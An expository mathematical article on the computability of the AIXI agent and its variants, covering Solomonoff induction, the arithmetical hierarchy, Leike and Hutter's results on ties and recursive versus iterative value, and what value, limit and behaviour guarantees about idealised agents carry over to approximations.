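# The Computability of AIXI and What Guarantees About Its Approximations Can Mean

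## AIXI, its guarantees, and degrees of uncomputability

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act well in an environment about which it starts with no specific information. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist then at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, proposed it in 2000. He combined sequential decision theory, which determines how to act given the right probabilities, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which supplies probabilities when the right ones are unknown. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He also wrote that its main drawback is that no computer can run it.

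Some researchers write programs that approximate AIXI with a feasible amount of computation. The best-known is MC-AIXI, introduced in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010). It replaces AIXI's hypotheses with context trees, a compact family of predictors that use only recent history, and its exhaustive planning with random sampling. Other researchers prove theorems about AIXI and agents with similar definitions, and some of those theorems concern safety. Whether a program that approximates the ideal agent also has a property proved for that agent depends on what the ideal agent computes, how uncomputable it is, and what sort of conclusion the theorem has.

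### The ideal agent

In cycle $t$ the agent emits an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, and an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the latest action. The only structural constraint is that an action cannot affect earlier percepts. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from rewards, usually makes the stronger assumption that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the last percept and action. In Hutter's setting, a percept from the first cycle can affect the percept a million cycles later.

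Suppose for a moment that the environment $\nu$ is known. The value of a policy $\pi$ after a history $h$, with cycle $t$ about to begin, is the expected discounted reward from then on:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma(k)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[r_k \mid h\right]$$

Here $\gamma(k)$ is a discount that makes the infinite sum finite, and $\Gamma_t$ is the total remaining discount, so dividing by it keeps the value between 0 and 1. If the environment stops producing percepts, the missing rewards count as zero. A policy is optimal in $\nu$ if no policy has a higher value at any history, and $\varepsilon$-optimal if at every history its value is less than $\varepsilon$ below the best attainable value.

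AIMU is the optimal agent in a known environment $\mu$ whose probabilities sum to 1. Hutter acknowledged that AIMU is unremarkable, since knowing the environment removes most of the problem and leaves only planning. The agent cannot fix its future actions in advance, because it will see more percepts before it has to choose the later ones. The calculation, usually called expectimax, therefore alternates between maximizing over the next action and averaging over the percepts that could follow it, until the end of the horizon. Done naively, this takes time exponential in the horizon. With two actions, four percepts and a horizon of twenty cycles, there are $8^{20}$ branches, about a billion billion.

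AIXI replaces the unknown $\mu$ with a mixture of hypotheses. The hypotheses are programs for a universal Turing machine $U$, which can run any program. A program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, which is the probability of generating it by flipping a fair coin for each bit. No valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, which expresses Occam's preference for simple explanations numerically without ruling any out. These starting weights are the universal prior.

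The same idea works for hypotheses that are themselves probabilistic. Write $w(\nu)$ for the prior weight of an environment $\nu$, proportional to 2 to the minus length of its shortest program. The universal mixture is

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),$$

the weighted average probability of the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ when the actions are $a_1,\dots,a_t$. The sum runs over all lower semicomputable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can approach from below. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) writes the same formula for any countable class of environments with any positive weights, and it uses the name AIXI for the optimal policy there too, so the name alone does not fix the hypotheses.

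Some programs that contribute to $\xi$ print a few percepts and then compute forever without printing another. The weight on such a program counts towards the percepts it printed but towards none of the possible next ones, so the probabilities of the next percept add up to less than 1. This makes $\xi$ a semimeasure rather than a measure, which is an ordinary probability distribution. AINU is the optimal agent for an environment that may be a semimeasure. Leike and Hutter (2017) point out in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that AIXI is the special case of AINU in which the environment is $\xi$, and that it is not a case of AIMU because $\xi$ is not a measure.

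For a finite horizon that looks $m$ cycles ahead, Veness and colleagues write the whole agent in one line:

$$a_t^{*}=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\bigl[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\cdots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\cdots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that print exactly the listed percepts when given the actions from the first cycle to the horizon. This gives the prior probability of one complete history, past and future. The square bracket is the reward the agent would collect in the future part of that history. The alternating maxima and sums are expectimax, and the "arg max" at the front picks the action with the largest total.

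Learning takes place inside the last sum, although the formula has no separate learning step. A program whose output disagrees with any past percept fails the condition under the sum and drops out. With probabilistic hypotheses the same thing happens by degrees, through Bayes' rule: after a history, the weight of $\nu$ becomes

$$\frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\sum_{\rho}w(\rho)\,\rho(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})},$$

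its prior weight times the probability it gave to the percepts that occurred, divided by the same product summed over all hypotheses. The division makes no difference to which action wins, since it scales every total equally.

The mixture learns quickly in the sense that its total expected prediction error is bounded. Veness and colleagues give a proof, adapted from Hutter, that the total expected squared difference between the mixture's predictions and the true probabilities over an infinite lifetime is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true environment. If that program is 100 bits long, the bound is about 69. The bound covers only percepts that follow the actions the agent actually takes.

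### Two programs and a silent third

Suppose only two programs on a machine produce any percepts. Program P has 3 bits and gives reward 1 whenever the agent goes left and 0 whenever it goes right. Program Q has 5 bits and does the reverse. Their weights are $1/8$ and $1/32$, which normalise to 0.8 and 0.2. With a horizon of one cycle, going left has expected reward 0.8 and going right 0.2, so the agent goes left.

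With a horizon of two cycles, the alternation begins to matter. The agent learns from the first reward which program is running, so it can always collect 1 in the second cycle. Going left first is therefore worth $0.8\times 2+0.2\times 1=1.8$, and going right first is worth $0.2\times 2+0.8\times 1=1.2$. A fixed plan of going left twice would be worth only 1.6. The difference of 0.2 comes from the case in which Q is running and the agent switches to going right in the second cycle.

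Suppose the agent goes left and receives 0. Program P printed a 1 at that point, so it no longer matches the history and drops out of the sum. Program Q now has all the remaining weight, the expected rewards become 0 for left and 1 for right, and the agent goes right from then on. If P were instead a probabilistic hypothesis that gave reward 1 for going left with probability 0.9, a single 0 would only reduce its weight, to $1/8\times 0.1=0.0125$ against 0.03125 for Q. After normalising, the weights would be 0.29 for P and 0.71 for Q, and the agent would still switch to going right.

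The agent's action depends on the rewards as well as on which hypothesis is likelier. If P gave a reward of only 0.2 for going left, then left would be worth 0.16 in the first cycle and right would still be worth 0.2, so the agent would go right even though it gives P 80 per cent of the weight.

We could do this arithmetic because the list of programs was complete. Suppose we add a third program, R, to the first cycle. R is only 2 bits long and has run for a year without printing anything. Its weight, $1/4$, is larger than those of P and Q together. If R eventually prints a percept that rewards going right, then right scores $1/4+1/32=9/32$ against $4/32$ for left, and the correct first action is right. If R never prints anything, the correct first action is left, so choosing the action requires finding out whether R will ever print. AIXI's definition puts no limit on running time, so a program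 that needs longer than the age of the universe to print its first percept has the same weight as a quick one of the same length.

### Degrees of uncomputability

That is a version of the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives the short proof. Suppose a program H could. Then we could build a program G that takes the number of a program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own number as input. G then loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When G is run on its own number, it stops exactly when H outputs that it runs forever, so H is wrong about G.

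Some uncomputable problems are harder than others, and much of AIXI theory works out how hard each one is. For example, take the number that is 1 if some program $p$ halts and 0 if it does not. No algorithm can compute this number for every $p$, but an algorithm can approach it from below by running $p$, reporting 0, and changing the report to 1 if $p$ halts. The reports never exceed the correct number and eventually reach it, but a report of 0, even after a year, may or may not be final. Numbers that an algorithm can approach from below in this way are called lower semicomputable. The universal mixture is lower semicomputable because an algorithm can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-\ell(q)}$ to a total whenever a program $q$ finishes printing the percepts in question. The total never decreases, but nobody knows at any point how much remains to be added.

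Some quantities are harder to compute because approximations to them can move in both directions. One example is whether $p$ halts on input 1 but not on input 2. A procedure can guess "no" at first, switch to "yes" if $p$ stops on input 1, and switch back to "no" if it also stops on input 2. After at most two changes, its answer stays correct. More generally, a quantity $f(x)$ is limit computable if there is a program $\varphi$ whose successive outputs $\varphi(x,1),\varphi(x,2),\dots$ converge to $f(x)$. The number of revisions can be arbitrarily large, and again no signal marks the last one. In 1965 the philosopher Hilary Putnam called predicates that can be settled this way "trial-and-error" predicates.

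The example with R shows why AIXI needs this weaker notion. Before R prints anything, P's normalised weight is 0.8. If R then prints a percept, the total weight rises from $5/32$ to $13/32$, which lowers P's share to $4/13$, about 0.31. Predictions are ratios of this kind, so a program can approach them only by trial and error, even though it can approach the mixture itself from below.

Even trial and error fails for some questions, such as whether $p$ halts on every input. A program can check the inputs one by one, but no finite number of successes settles the question, and the program can't distinguish an input on which $p$ runs forever from one on which $p$ is slow. No guessing procedure settles on the right answer for every $p$. Logicians classify such questions by writing them with the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" in front of a condition that a program can check. "There is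 a step at which $p$ stops" needs one quantifier, while "for every input there is a step at which $p$ stops" needs two, of alternating type. Counting the alternating blocks of quantifiers gives the arithmetical hierarchy, which Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski worked out in the 1940s. $\Sigma^0_n$ contains the questions with $n$ alternating blocks that start with "there exists", $\Pi^0_n$ contains those that start with "for all", and $\Delta^0_n$ contains the questions that can be written both ways.

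| Level | Form | Example | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta^0_1$, computable | a finite check | Does $p$ halt within 1,000 steps? | answer and stop |
| $\Sigma^0_1$ | there exists | Does $p$ ever halt? | confirm a "yes" |
| $\Pi^0_1$ | for all | Does $p$ run forever? | confirm a "no" |
| $\Delta^0_2$, limit computable | both two-quantifier forms | Does $p$ halt on input 1 but not on input 2? | guess, and eventually stay right |
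| $\Sigma^0_2$ | there exists, for all | Does $p$ halt on only finitely many inputs? | guess, for some $p$ without ever settling on the right answer |
| $\Pi^0_2$ | for all, there exists | Does $p$ halt on every input? | guess, for some $p$ without ever settling on the right answer |
| $\Delta^0_3$ | both three-quantifier forms | Does $p$ halt on every input while $p'$ does not? | guess, as in the two rows above |

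The arithmetical hierarchy classifies a real-valued function $f$ by the set of pairs $(x, q)$, with $q$ rational, for which $f(x) > q$. If this set is $\Sigma^0_1$, then $f$ is lower semicomputable, and if it is $\Delta^0_2$, then $f$ is limit computable. The hierarchy classifies a policy by the set of pairs $(h, a)$ for which $a$ is the policy's action after history $h$.

Oracles give another way to describe the levels. A halting oracle is a component that answers halting questions correctly and at once. A theorem that Joseph Shoenfield published in 1959 shows that a machine with this oracle can decide exactly the limit computable questions. The machine still cannot solve the halting problem for machines with the same oracle. An oracle for that harder problem would make the questions in $\Delta^0_3$ decidable, and the pattern continues without end.

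Leike and Hutter require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable ($\Delta^0_2$). They write that AIXI and its relatives are meant to answer how to solve learning in theory, and that such answers are useless if an ordinary Turing machine cannot approximate them. They chose this level because limit computable functions are the ones with an anytime algorithm, a program that one can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer and whose answers become correct if it runs long enough. No program without an oracle converges to a function above that level. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, reports that AIXI itself fails this requirement while suitable epsilon-optimal versions meet it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the result for the epsilon-optimal versions uses only the limit computability of the value function.

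Veness and colleagues describe AIXI as an optimality notion, comparable to the minimax principle in decision theory, that defines the best behaviour given unlimited computation and can guide the design of practical algorithms. An ideal can serve this purpose even if no program converges to it. Carrying a theorem over from the ideal to a program requires more, and Leike and Hutter's condition seems to be the minimum requirement.

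Limit computability is also a weak guarantee, because it gives no rate of convergence. In the example above, a program that follows the obvious procedure and stops after a year answers "left", but the correct answer may be "right". If an ideal agent is limit computable, some program eventually converges to it, but that doesn't imply that a particular program is close after running for an hour.

### Value, limit and behaviour guarantees

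Theorems about ideal agents end in different sorts of conclusion, and these survive approximation to very different degrees.

A value guarantee is a bound on lost expected reward. The standard one is epsilon-optimality, which requires a policy $\pi$ to satisfy $V^{*}_{\nu}(h)-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)<\varepsilon$ at every history $h$, where $V^{*}_{\nu}(h)$ is the best attainable value in environment $\nu$. The loss depends on which environment $\nu$ is. AIXI loses nothing when $\nu$ is the mixture $\xi$, because Hutter defined it to maximize value in $\xi$, but it may lose a lot in the true environment. For example, if program Q is running, AIXI goes left in the first cycle and gets 0, while AIMU goes right and gets 1.

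AIXI's best-known optimality claim is a value guarantee of this relative kind. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound of the Legg–Hutter score, which measures an agent's intelligence as its expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Neither the agent nor the score is computable. Leike objects that the score depends crucially on the choice of prior and is therefore subjective. He also shows that an unlucky or adversarial prior makes a Bayesian agent misbehave drastically. The choice of prior already matters in the example, where the same definition makes the agent go right on a machine that encodes Q in 3 bits and P in 5.

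A limit guarantee describes what happens as time goes to infinity. Leike and Hutter use one from Hutter's earlier work: for any policy $\pi$ and any true environment $\mu$ in the class, the difference between $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$ and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ goes to zero with probability 1 along the history that $\pi$ produces. The agent therefore ends up with the right expectations about the rewards of its own policy. The class is broad, but it excludes a world that contains a second AIXI, because AIXI is not lower semicomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the mixture's predictions need not converge to the truth in such cases.

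An example of Hutter's shows that an agent can have correct expectations and still do disastrously. In one environment, taking action 1 first leads to reward 1 forever (heaven), and taking action 0 first leads to reward 0 forever (hell). In a second environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped. Either first action leads to hell in one of the environments, so no policy does well in both. An agent in hell soon predicts zero reward with great accuracy, so its expectations converge as the theorem requires.

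Leike proves a stronger limit guarantee for Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws one hypothesis according to the current weights and acts as if it were true. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its value converges to that of the optimal policy. AIXI lacks this property because it explores too little to overcome the bias of its prior. But asymptotic optimality also does not rule out a fatal first step, because value counts only reward from the present history on, and the best attainable value in hell is zero. Neither theorem bounds how long convergence takes.

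A behaviour guarantee is a statement that the agent does, or does not, take a given act, for instance that it never disables its off switch or, in the one-cycle example, that it goes left first. People most want safety theorems of this form, but it is also the form most fragile under approximation. In the example, left beats right by 0.6, so every policy whose loss there is below 0.6 has to go left, and the guarantee holds even with a large error. If P's reward for going left is 0.26 instead of 1, left is worth 0.208 and right 0.2. AIXI still goes left, but a program that is epsilon-optimal with $\varepsilon=0.01$ may go right. A theorem that AIXI never goes right would then be true but would give no information about the program.

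## Identifying which AIXI a theorem describes

Several different agents go by the name AIXI. They are not equally uncomputable, and a proof about one does not automatically cover the others. *From AGI to ASI*, for instance, calls AIXI uncomputable without specifying a version. That is true of every version, but whether any program converges to the agent depends on how the agent treats hypotheses that stop producing percepts, how it adds up rewards in an environment that may stop, which action it takes when two are equally good, and which universal machine supplies the weights.

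Leike and Hutter placed most of these versions in the arithmetical hierarchy, in the journal paper printed in March 2018. They prove upper bounds for all of them and lower bounds for most. An upper bound such as $\Delta^0_3$ means that the object is no harder than that level. A lower bound such as "$\Sigma^0_1$-hard" means that anyone who had the object could use it to answer every $\Sigma^0_1$ question, including whether a given program halts. No program that must answer and stop can compute a $\Sigma^0_1$-hard agent, but a program may still converge to one, because the halting problem is itself limit computable. $\Pi^0_2$-hardness rules out convergence as well.

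### The predictor

AIXI's mixture is an interactive version of Solomonoff's prior, which predicts strings of bits without any actions. The prior $M(x)$ is the probability that a universal machine $U$ prints a string beginning with $x$ when it reads coin flips as its program:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The probability that the bit $b$ follows $x$ is the ratio $M(xb)/M(x)$. As with the mixture, a program can approach $M$ from below, but it can approach the ratio only through estimates that may rise or fall.

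As in the mixture, silent programs make $M(x0)+M(x1)$ less than $M(x)$. There are two common ways to close this gap. Solomonoff's normalisation rescales the probabilities of the next bit at every step so that they add up to 1, and keeps the ratio between them. The measure mixture $\overline{M}$ instead leaves out every program that does not print forever:

$$\overline{M}(x)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\sum_{y\text{ of length }n}M(xy)$$

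Normalisation and the measure mixture differ in how much one must know about a silent program like R. Normalisation counts R's weight if R will eventually print the next bit, a condition with one quantifier. The measure mixture counts R's weight only if R will go on printing forever. That condition has two quantifiers, because for every $n$ there must be a step at which the $n$th bit appears.

| Predictor | Probability of a string | Probability of the next bits |
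|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior $M$ | $\Sigma^0_1$, lower semicomputable | $\Delta^0_2$, limit computable |
| Normalised prior | $\Delta^0_2$ | $\Delta^0_2$ |
| Measure mixture $\overline{M}$ | $\Pi^0_2$ | $\Delta^0_3$ |
| Normalised measure mixture | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_3$ |

These levels first appeared in Leike and Hutter's 2015 conference paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. The levels for $M$ and its normalised form are the lowest possible on every universal machine. For the measure mixtures, Leike and Hutter prove this only on a machine they construct, and they leave open whether it holds on all universal machines.

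The machine contains a program $p_n$ for each number $n$. First, $p_n$ prints $n+1$ ones and a zero as a marker. It then runs program number $n$ on input 0, prints another zero if that run halts, and does the same for input 1, and so on. So $p_n$ prints forever exactly if program $n$ halts on every input. The machine pairs every other program with a copy that prints the opposite bits, so those programs contribute equally to $\overline{M}$ of the marker and $\overline{M}$ of its bitwise opposite. The difference between these two values is $2^{-(n+2)}$ if program $n$ halts on every input, and 0 otherwise. A program that converged to $\overline{M}$ could therefore be used to converge to the right answer about whether program $n$ halts on every input, for every $n$, and no program can do that.

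The proof that $M$ itself is not computable is shorter, and it also applies to practical predictors. Suppose that some program computed the probabilities $M(xb)/M(x)$. We could then write a program D that repeatedly computes the probability that the next bit is 1, then prints 0 if that probability is more than one half and 1 otherwise. Each bit D prints has a probability of at most one half, so $M$ gives the first $t$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But D is also one of the programs in the sum that defines $M$. If D is 100 bits long, it contributes $2^{-100}$ to the probability of everything it prints, however long. The probability of the first 101 bits would then have to be both at most $2^{-101}$ and at least $2^{-100}$, which is impossible.

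$M$ avoids the contradiction only because it is not computable, which means D is not a program. For every computable predictor, including the context trees of MC-AIXI, there is a computable sequence that contradicts its prediction at every bit.

The learning guarantees for $M$ also hold for the normalised prior, because it is never smaller than $M$. The normalised prior also remains limit computable, meaning that a program can converge to it. With the measure mixture, the predictor alone may not be limit computable. So if a theorem needs probabilities that add up to 1, it matters whether they come from normalising $M$ or from the measure mixture.

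### No version of AIXI is computable

Leike and Hutter use the same idea to prove that AIXI is not computable on any universal machine. Suppose a program computes a policy $\pi$ that is optimal in the mixture $\xi$. Define an environment $\mu$ that simulates $\pi$ and gives reward 0 until the agent's action differs from $\pi$'s, and reward 1 in every cycle from then on. Since $\pi$ is computable, $\mu$ is also computable, so it is one of AIXI's hypotheses and has positive weight $w(\mu)$, say $2^{-1000}$.

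Let $\pi$ act in $\mu$. It never deviates from itself, so it receives reward 0 in every cycle. By the limit guarantee for an agent's expectations about its own policy, the value of $\pi$ in the mixture converges to its value in $\mu$, which is 0. Since $\pi$ is optimal in the mixture, its value there is the optimal value $V^{*}_{\xi}$. Therefore $V^{*}_{\xi}(h) < 2^{-1000}$ for some history $h$.

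At that point, consider a policy $\pi'$ that deviates. In $\mu$ it gets reward 1 forever, so its value there is 1. Its value in the mixture is the average of its values in all the hypotheses, weighted by their current weights. The current weight of $\mu$ is at least its prior weight, because $\mu$ predicted every percept so far with certainty and Bayes' rule divides by a number no larger than 1. The other hypotheses cannot pull the average below $\mu$'s contribution, since no reward is negative. So

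$$w(\mu)>V^{*}_{\xi}(h)\;\ge\;V^{\pi'}_{\xi}(h)\;\ge\;w(\mu),$$

which is a contradiction.

The proof makes no assumption about the universal machine or about how $\pi$ breaks ties, so it covers every optimal policy on every machine. It does require $\pi$ to be exactly optimal, because if $\pi$ could fall short of optimal by some $\varepsilon$ larger than $w(\mu)$, the last step would not produce a contradiction.

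For any deterministic program that acts, there is a computable environment that simulates the program and gives it reward 0 forever, but gives reward 1 forever after to an agent that deviates once from the program's actions. This construction does not apply to AIXI, because its hypotheses exclude any environment that simulates AIXI.

### Ties between actions

Because AIMU knows its environment, a program can compute the value of each action to any accuracy, provided that the environment's probabilities add up to 1 and the discount is computable. When the probabilities add up to 1, lower bounds on them also give upper bounds. If three percepts are possible and their probabilities are at least 0.5, 0.3 and 0.19, none of these figures can be off by more than 0.01. The program can also ignore rewards so distant that they carry almost no discount weight.

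A program that can approximate the value of each action to any precision still may not be able to determine which action is optimal. If two actions both have the value 0.5, the program finds them equal to within 0.01 and to within a billionth, but it can never rule out a difference in some later digit. Leike and Hutter's upper bound for exact AIMU is therefore $\Delta^0_2$, one level above its value function. An epsilon-optimal policy for AIMU avoids this problem and is computable.

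In an environment that may stop producing percepts, the value itself is harder to compute. It is the expected reward, weighted by the probability of the history so far, divided by that probability. A program can approach both numbers from below, since rewards are not negative and the expected reward therefore only grows as the horizon gets longer. This makes the value limit computable, like the mixture's predictions, and the program's estimates come without error bounds. If one action is worth 0.7 and the other 0.5, the estimates eventually separate and the program's choice settles. If both are worth 0.5, the estimates can overtake each other forever, and the choice may never settle. A rule such as "take the first action in a tie" does not help, because the program cannot recognise a tie.

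Leike and Hutter prove that if the optimal value function is at level $\Delta^0_n$, some optimal policy is at level $\Delta^0_{n+1}$. They rank the actions and define the policy to take action $a$ if $a$ is strictly better than every action ranked above it and at least as good as every action ranked below it. "Strictly better" means that a rational number lies between the two values, and "at least as good" means that no rational number lies between them in the other direction. The first condition begins with "there exists" and the second with "for all", so their combination is generally only at the next level up. AINU is therefore $\Delta^0_3$.

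The proof that ties can be this hard uses an environment $\nu$ in which the agent's choice depends on whether a program halts on every input. The agent first observes fair coin flips until a 0 appears. If $n$ ones came before the 0, the agent's next choice concerns program $n$. Action $\beta$ gives reward 1 forever. Action $\alpha$ gives the same if program $n$ halts on a certain input $i$, and otherwise no further percept ever comes. The agent does not know $i$, which is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, and so on.

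The value of $\beta$ is 1, and the value of $\alpha$ is the total probability of the inputs on which program $n$ halts. If program $n$ runs forever on input 20 and halts on all others, the value of $\alpha$ is $1-2^{-21}$. The two actions tie only if program $n$ halts on every input. An agent that is optimal in $\nu$ and prefers $\alpha$ in ties takes $\alpha$ exactly when program $n$ halts on every input, which makes this agent $\Pi^0_2$-hard. A program that approximates this agent may run program $n$ on the first million inputs and find that it halts on all of them, but that shows only that the value of $\alpha$ is at least $1-2^{-1000000}$, which is still less than the value of $\beta$.

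The result depends entirely on the tie rule. In the same environment, the policy that always takes $\beta$ is also optimal, because it gets the highest possible reward after every choice, and a one-line program computes it. Leike and Hutter write that it is irrelevant how an agent breaks ties. This is true of the agent's value but not of its computability, since one optimal policy can be $\Pi^0_2$-hard while another is trivial to compute. So it matters whether a theorem covers every optimal policy or only the one that a particular tie rule selects.

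### What the theorems establish for AIXI itself

The upper bound for AINU covers every lower semicomputable environment, including the mixture $\xi$, so it holds for AIXI too. The $\Pi^0_2$ lower bound does not extend to AIXI, because Leike and Hutter proved it for one environment $\nu$ that they chose.

The mixture would still be universal with $\nu$ added, but the argument needs $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to have exactly equal value, and the rest of the mixture will generally give them slightly different values. For AIXI, Leike and Hutter instead build a universal machine on which the values of two actions differ by a fixed margin, with the better action depending on whether a given program halts. The margin outweighs the other hypotheses, but it encodes only a halting question.

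For exact AIXI with the value function used so far, no optimal policy is computable for any universal machine, every optimal policy is $\Sigma^0_1$-hard for one specially built machine, and some optimal policy is $\Delta^0_3$ for every machine. These results do not rule out a limit computable AIXI.

Yet Leike and Hutter write in the abstract of the journal paper that AIXI "is not limit computable, thus it cannot be approximated using finite computation". They do not prove this for this version of AIXI. If AIXI's actions tied after only finitely many histories on some universal machine, a program could store the right action for each of those histories and converge to the right action after every other history, so AIXI on that machine would be limit computable. Leike and Hutter list as open whether ties can be this rare, but they ask this about an older version of AIXI, which they do prove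 is not limit computable.

### Recursive and iterative value

The older version uses a different definition of value, which Hutter gave in his 2005 book. The definition used so far is the recursive one. It multiplies each reward by the probability that the environment lasts long enough to produce that reward, and then adds up the results. The iterative definition adds up the rewards first, as far as some cycle $m$, multiplies the total by the probability that the environment lasts until $m$, and lets $m$ go to infinity:

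$$W^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_t\cdots e_m}\nu(e_{1:m}\mid e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{1:m})\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma(k)\,r_k$$

If the environment never stops, the iterative and recursive values agree, so AIMU is the same agent under both. If the environment may stop, the iterative value counts only rewards in histories that go on forever.

Leike and Hutter illustrate the difference with an environment that offers one choice. Action $\alpha$ gives reward 1 and ends the environment. Action $\beta$ gives a tiny reward $\varepsilon$, and then the environment continues forever with reward 0. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01 and let the discount be 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on. The recursive value of $\alpha$ is 0.5 and that of $\beta$ is 0.005. The iterative value of $\beta$ is also 0.005, but that of $\alpha$ is 0, because the probability of reaching the second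 cycle after $\alpha$ is 0. So the iterative agent takes $\beta$, which gives a hundredth of the reward of $\alpha$, and therefore does not maximise expected reward in such environments.

Veness and colleagues' one-line formula for AIXI has the iterative form with a finite horizon, because it multiplies the whole sum of rewards by the weight of programs that print every percept up to the horizon. With a horizon of two cycles, it also gives $\alpha$ a score of 0 in this environment.

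The iterative value is also harder to compute. Leike and Hutter construct a case in which action $\alpha$ gives reward 1/2 forever, while action $\beta$ gives reward 1 in each cycle for as long as program $n$ halts on one input after another. The environment ends at the first input on which program $n$ runs forever. Under the iterative definition, $\beta$ is worth 1 if program $n$ halts on every input and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore chooses $\beta$ exactly when program $n$ halts on every input, which is a $\Pi^0_2$ question. The values of the two actions always differ by 1/2, so the result does not depend on ties.

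Under the recursive definition, the rewards before the end still count. A program can approach the value of $\beta$ from below by adding one more reward whenever it detects that a program $n$ has halted.

| Object | Recursive value | Iterative value |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal value function | $\Delta^0_2$ | $\Pi^0_2$ |
| AIMU | $\Delta^0_2$ | $\Delta^0_2$, the same agent |
| AINU | $\Delta^0_3$; $\Pi^0_2$-hard in one environment with a fixed tie rule | $\Delta^0_4$; $\Sigma^0_3$-hard in one environment with a fixed tie rule |
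| AIXI | $\Delta^0_3$; $\Sigma^0_1$-hard on one machine; not computable on any | $\Delta^0_4$; $\Pi^0_2$-hard on one machine; not computable on any |

The margin remains when the construction is included in a universal mixture. On a suitable machine, even an epsilon-optimal iterative AIXI is therefore $\Pi^0_2$-hard, so no program converges to it.

The sentence in the abstract comes from *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), where "AIXI" meant the iterative agent unless otherwise specified. Leike and Hutter had the theorem for that agent. They gave two reasons why AIXI is not limit computable, ties and the iterative value, and proposed the recursive value as the remedy for the second. For the journal paper, they rewrote everything in terms of the recursive value, which they consider the correct one, but kept the sentence. Leike's 2016 thesis also includes it, alongside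 the same computability levels as the journal paper. The published proofs in all three works support the claim for iterative AIXI on a specially built machine, but do not settle it for the recursive agent.

The 2015 paper on AIXI also uses different notation from the thesis and the journal paper. It writes $V$ for the iterative value and $W$ for the recursive one, while the other two works swap the letters. Anyone who combines a bound on $V$ from the 2015 paper with a definition from the journal paper gets the wrong level.

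For finite lifetimes, the 2015 paper classifies the exact iterative and recursive agents as $\Delta^0_3$ when the lifetime is given as an input. For any one fixed lifetime, only finitely many histories matter, so some program can look up an optimal policy in a finite table, though nobody has a way to find out which table is the right one.

Even the definition of an environment can change the result. In the journal paper, an environment is lower semicomputable if a program can approach the probability of a whole sequence of percepts from below. Leike's thesis chapter on agents that face other agents instead requires this for the probability of each next percept. Leike and Hutter note that this makes no difference for AINU, but that the mixture over all such environments is no longer lower semicomputable. The proof that AIXI's value is limit computable then fails at its first step.

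### Missing probability as ignorance

The recursive and iterative values differ only because a semimeasure's probabilities can sum to less than 1. Both definitions are compatible with reading the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends, which some researchers call the agent's death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter propose reading the missing probability as ignorance instead. On their reading, some hypotheses have stopped making predictions, and the agent does not know what comes next in the cases they should have covered.

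Suppose that a semimeasure gives probability 0.5 to one percept and 0.3 to the only other one. On the ignorance reading, the missing 0.2 could belong to either percept, so the first could have any probability from 0.5 to 0.7. The semimeasure thus stands for a whole set of probability distributions. Wyeth and Hutter score a policy by its lowest expected reward over all distributions in the set. They compute this minimum with the Choquet integral, a form of integration for probabilities that do not add up. For a non-negative quantity $f$, such as the discounted sum of rewards, it is

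$$\int_0^{\infty}\nu(f\ge b)\,db$$

which is the usual expected value if $\nu$ is an ordinary probability distribution.

If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, this score equals the recursive value. In the worst case, all the missing probability goes to histories in which every further reward is 0, and the recursive definition also adds nothing after the environment stops. The recursive value therefore does not depend on interpreting the missing probability as the chance that the environment stops.

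The two readings can lead to different choices when 0 is not a possible reward. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which action 1 gives reward 1, and action 2 gives reward 2 but ends the interaction with probability 1/2 each time. The discount is again 1/2, 1/4, and so on. Always taking action 1 has value 1. Always taking action 2 has a recursive value of 2/3, since the chance of still receiving rewards halves in every cycle. On the ignorance reading, its value is 4/3, because the agent gets 2 while the interaction lasts and at least 1, the lowest possible reward, in every later cycle. The agent therefore prefers always taking action 1 under the recursive value, but always taking action 2 on the ignorance reading.

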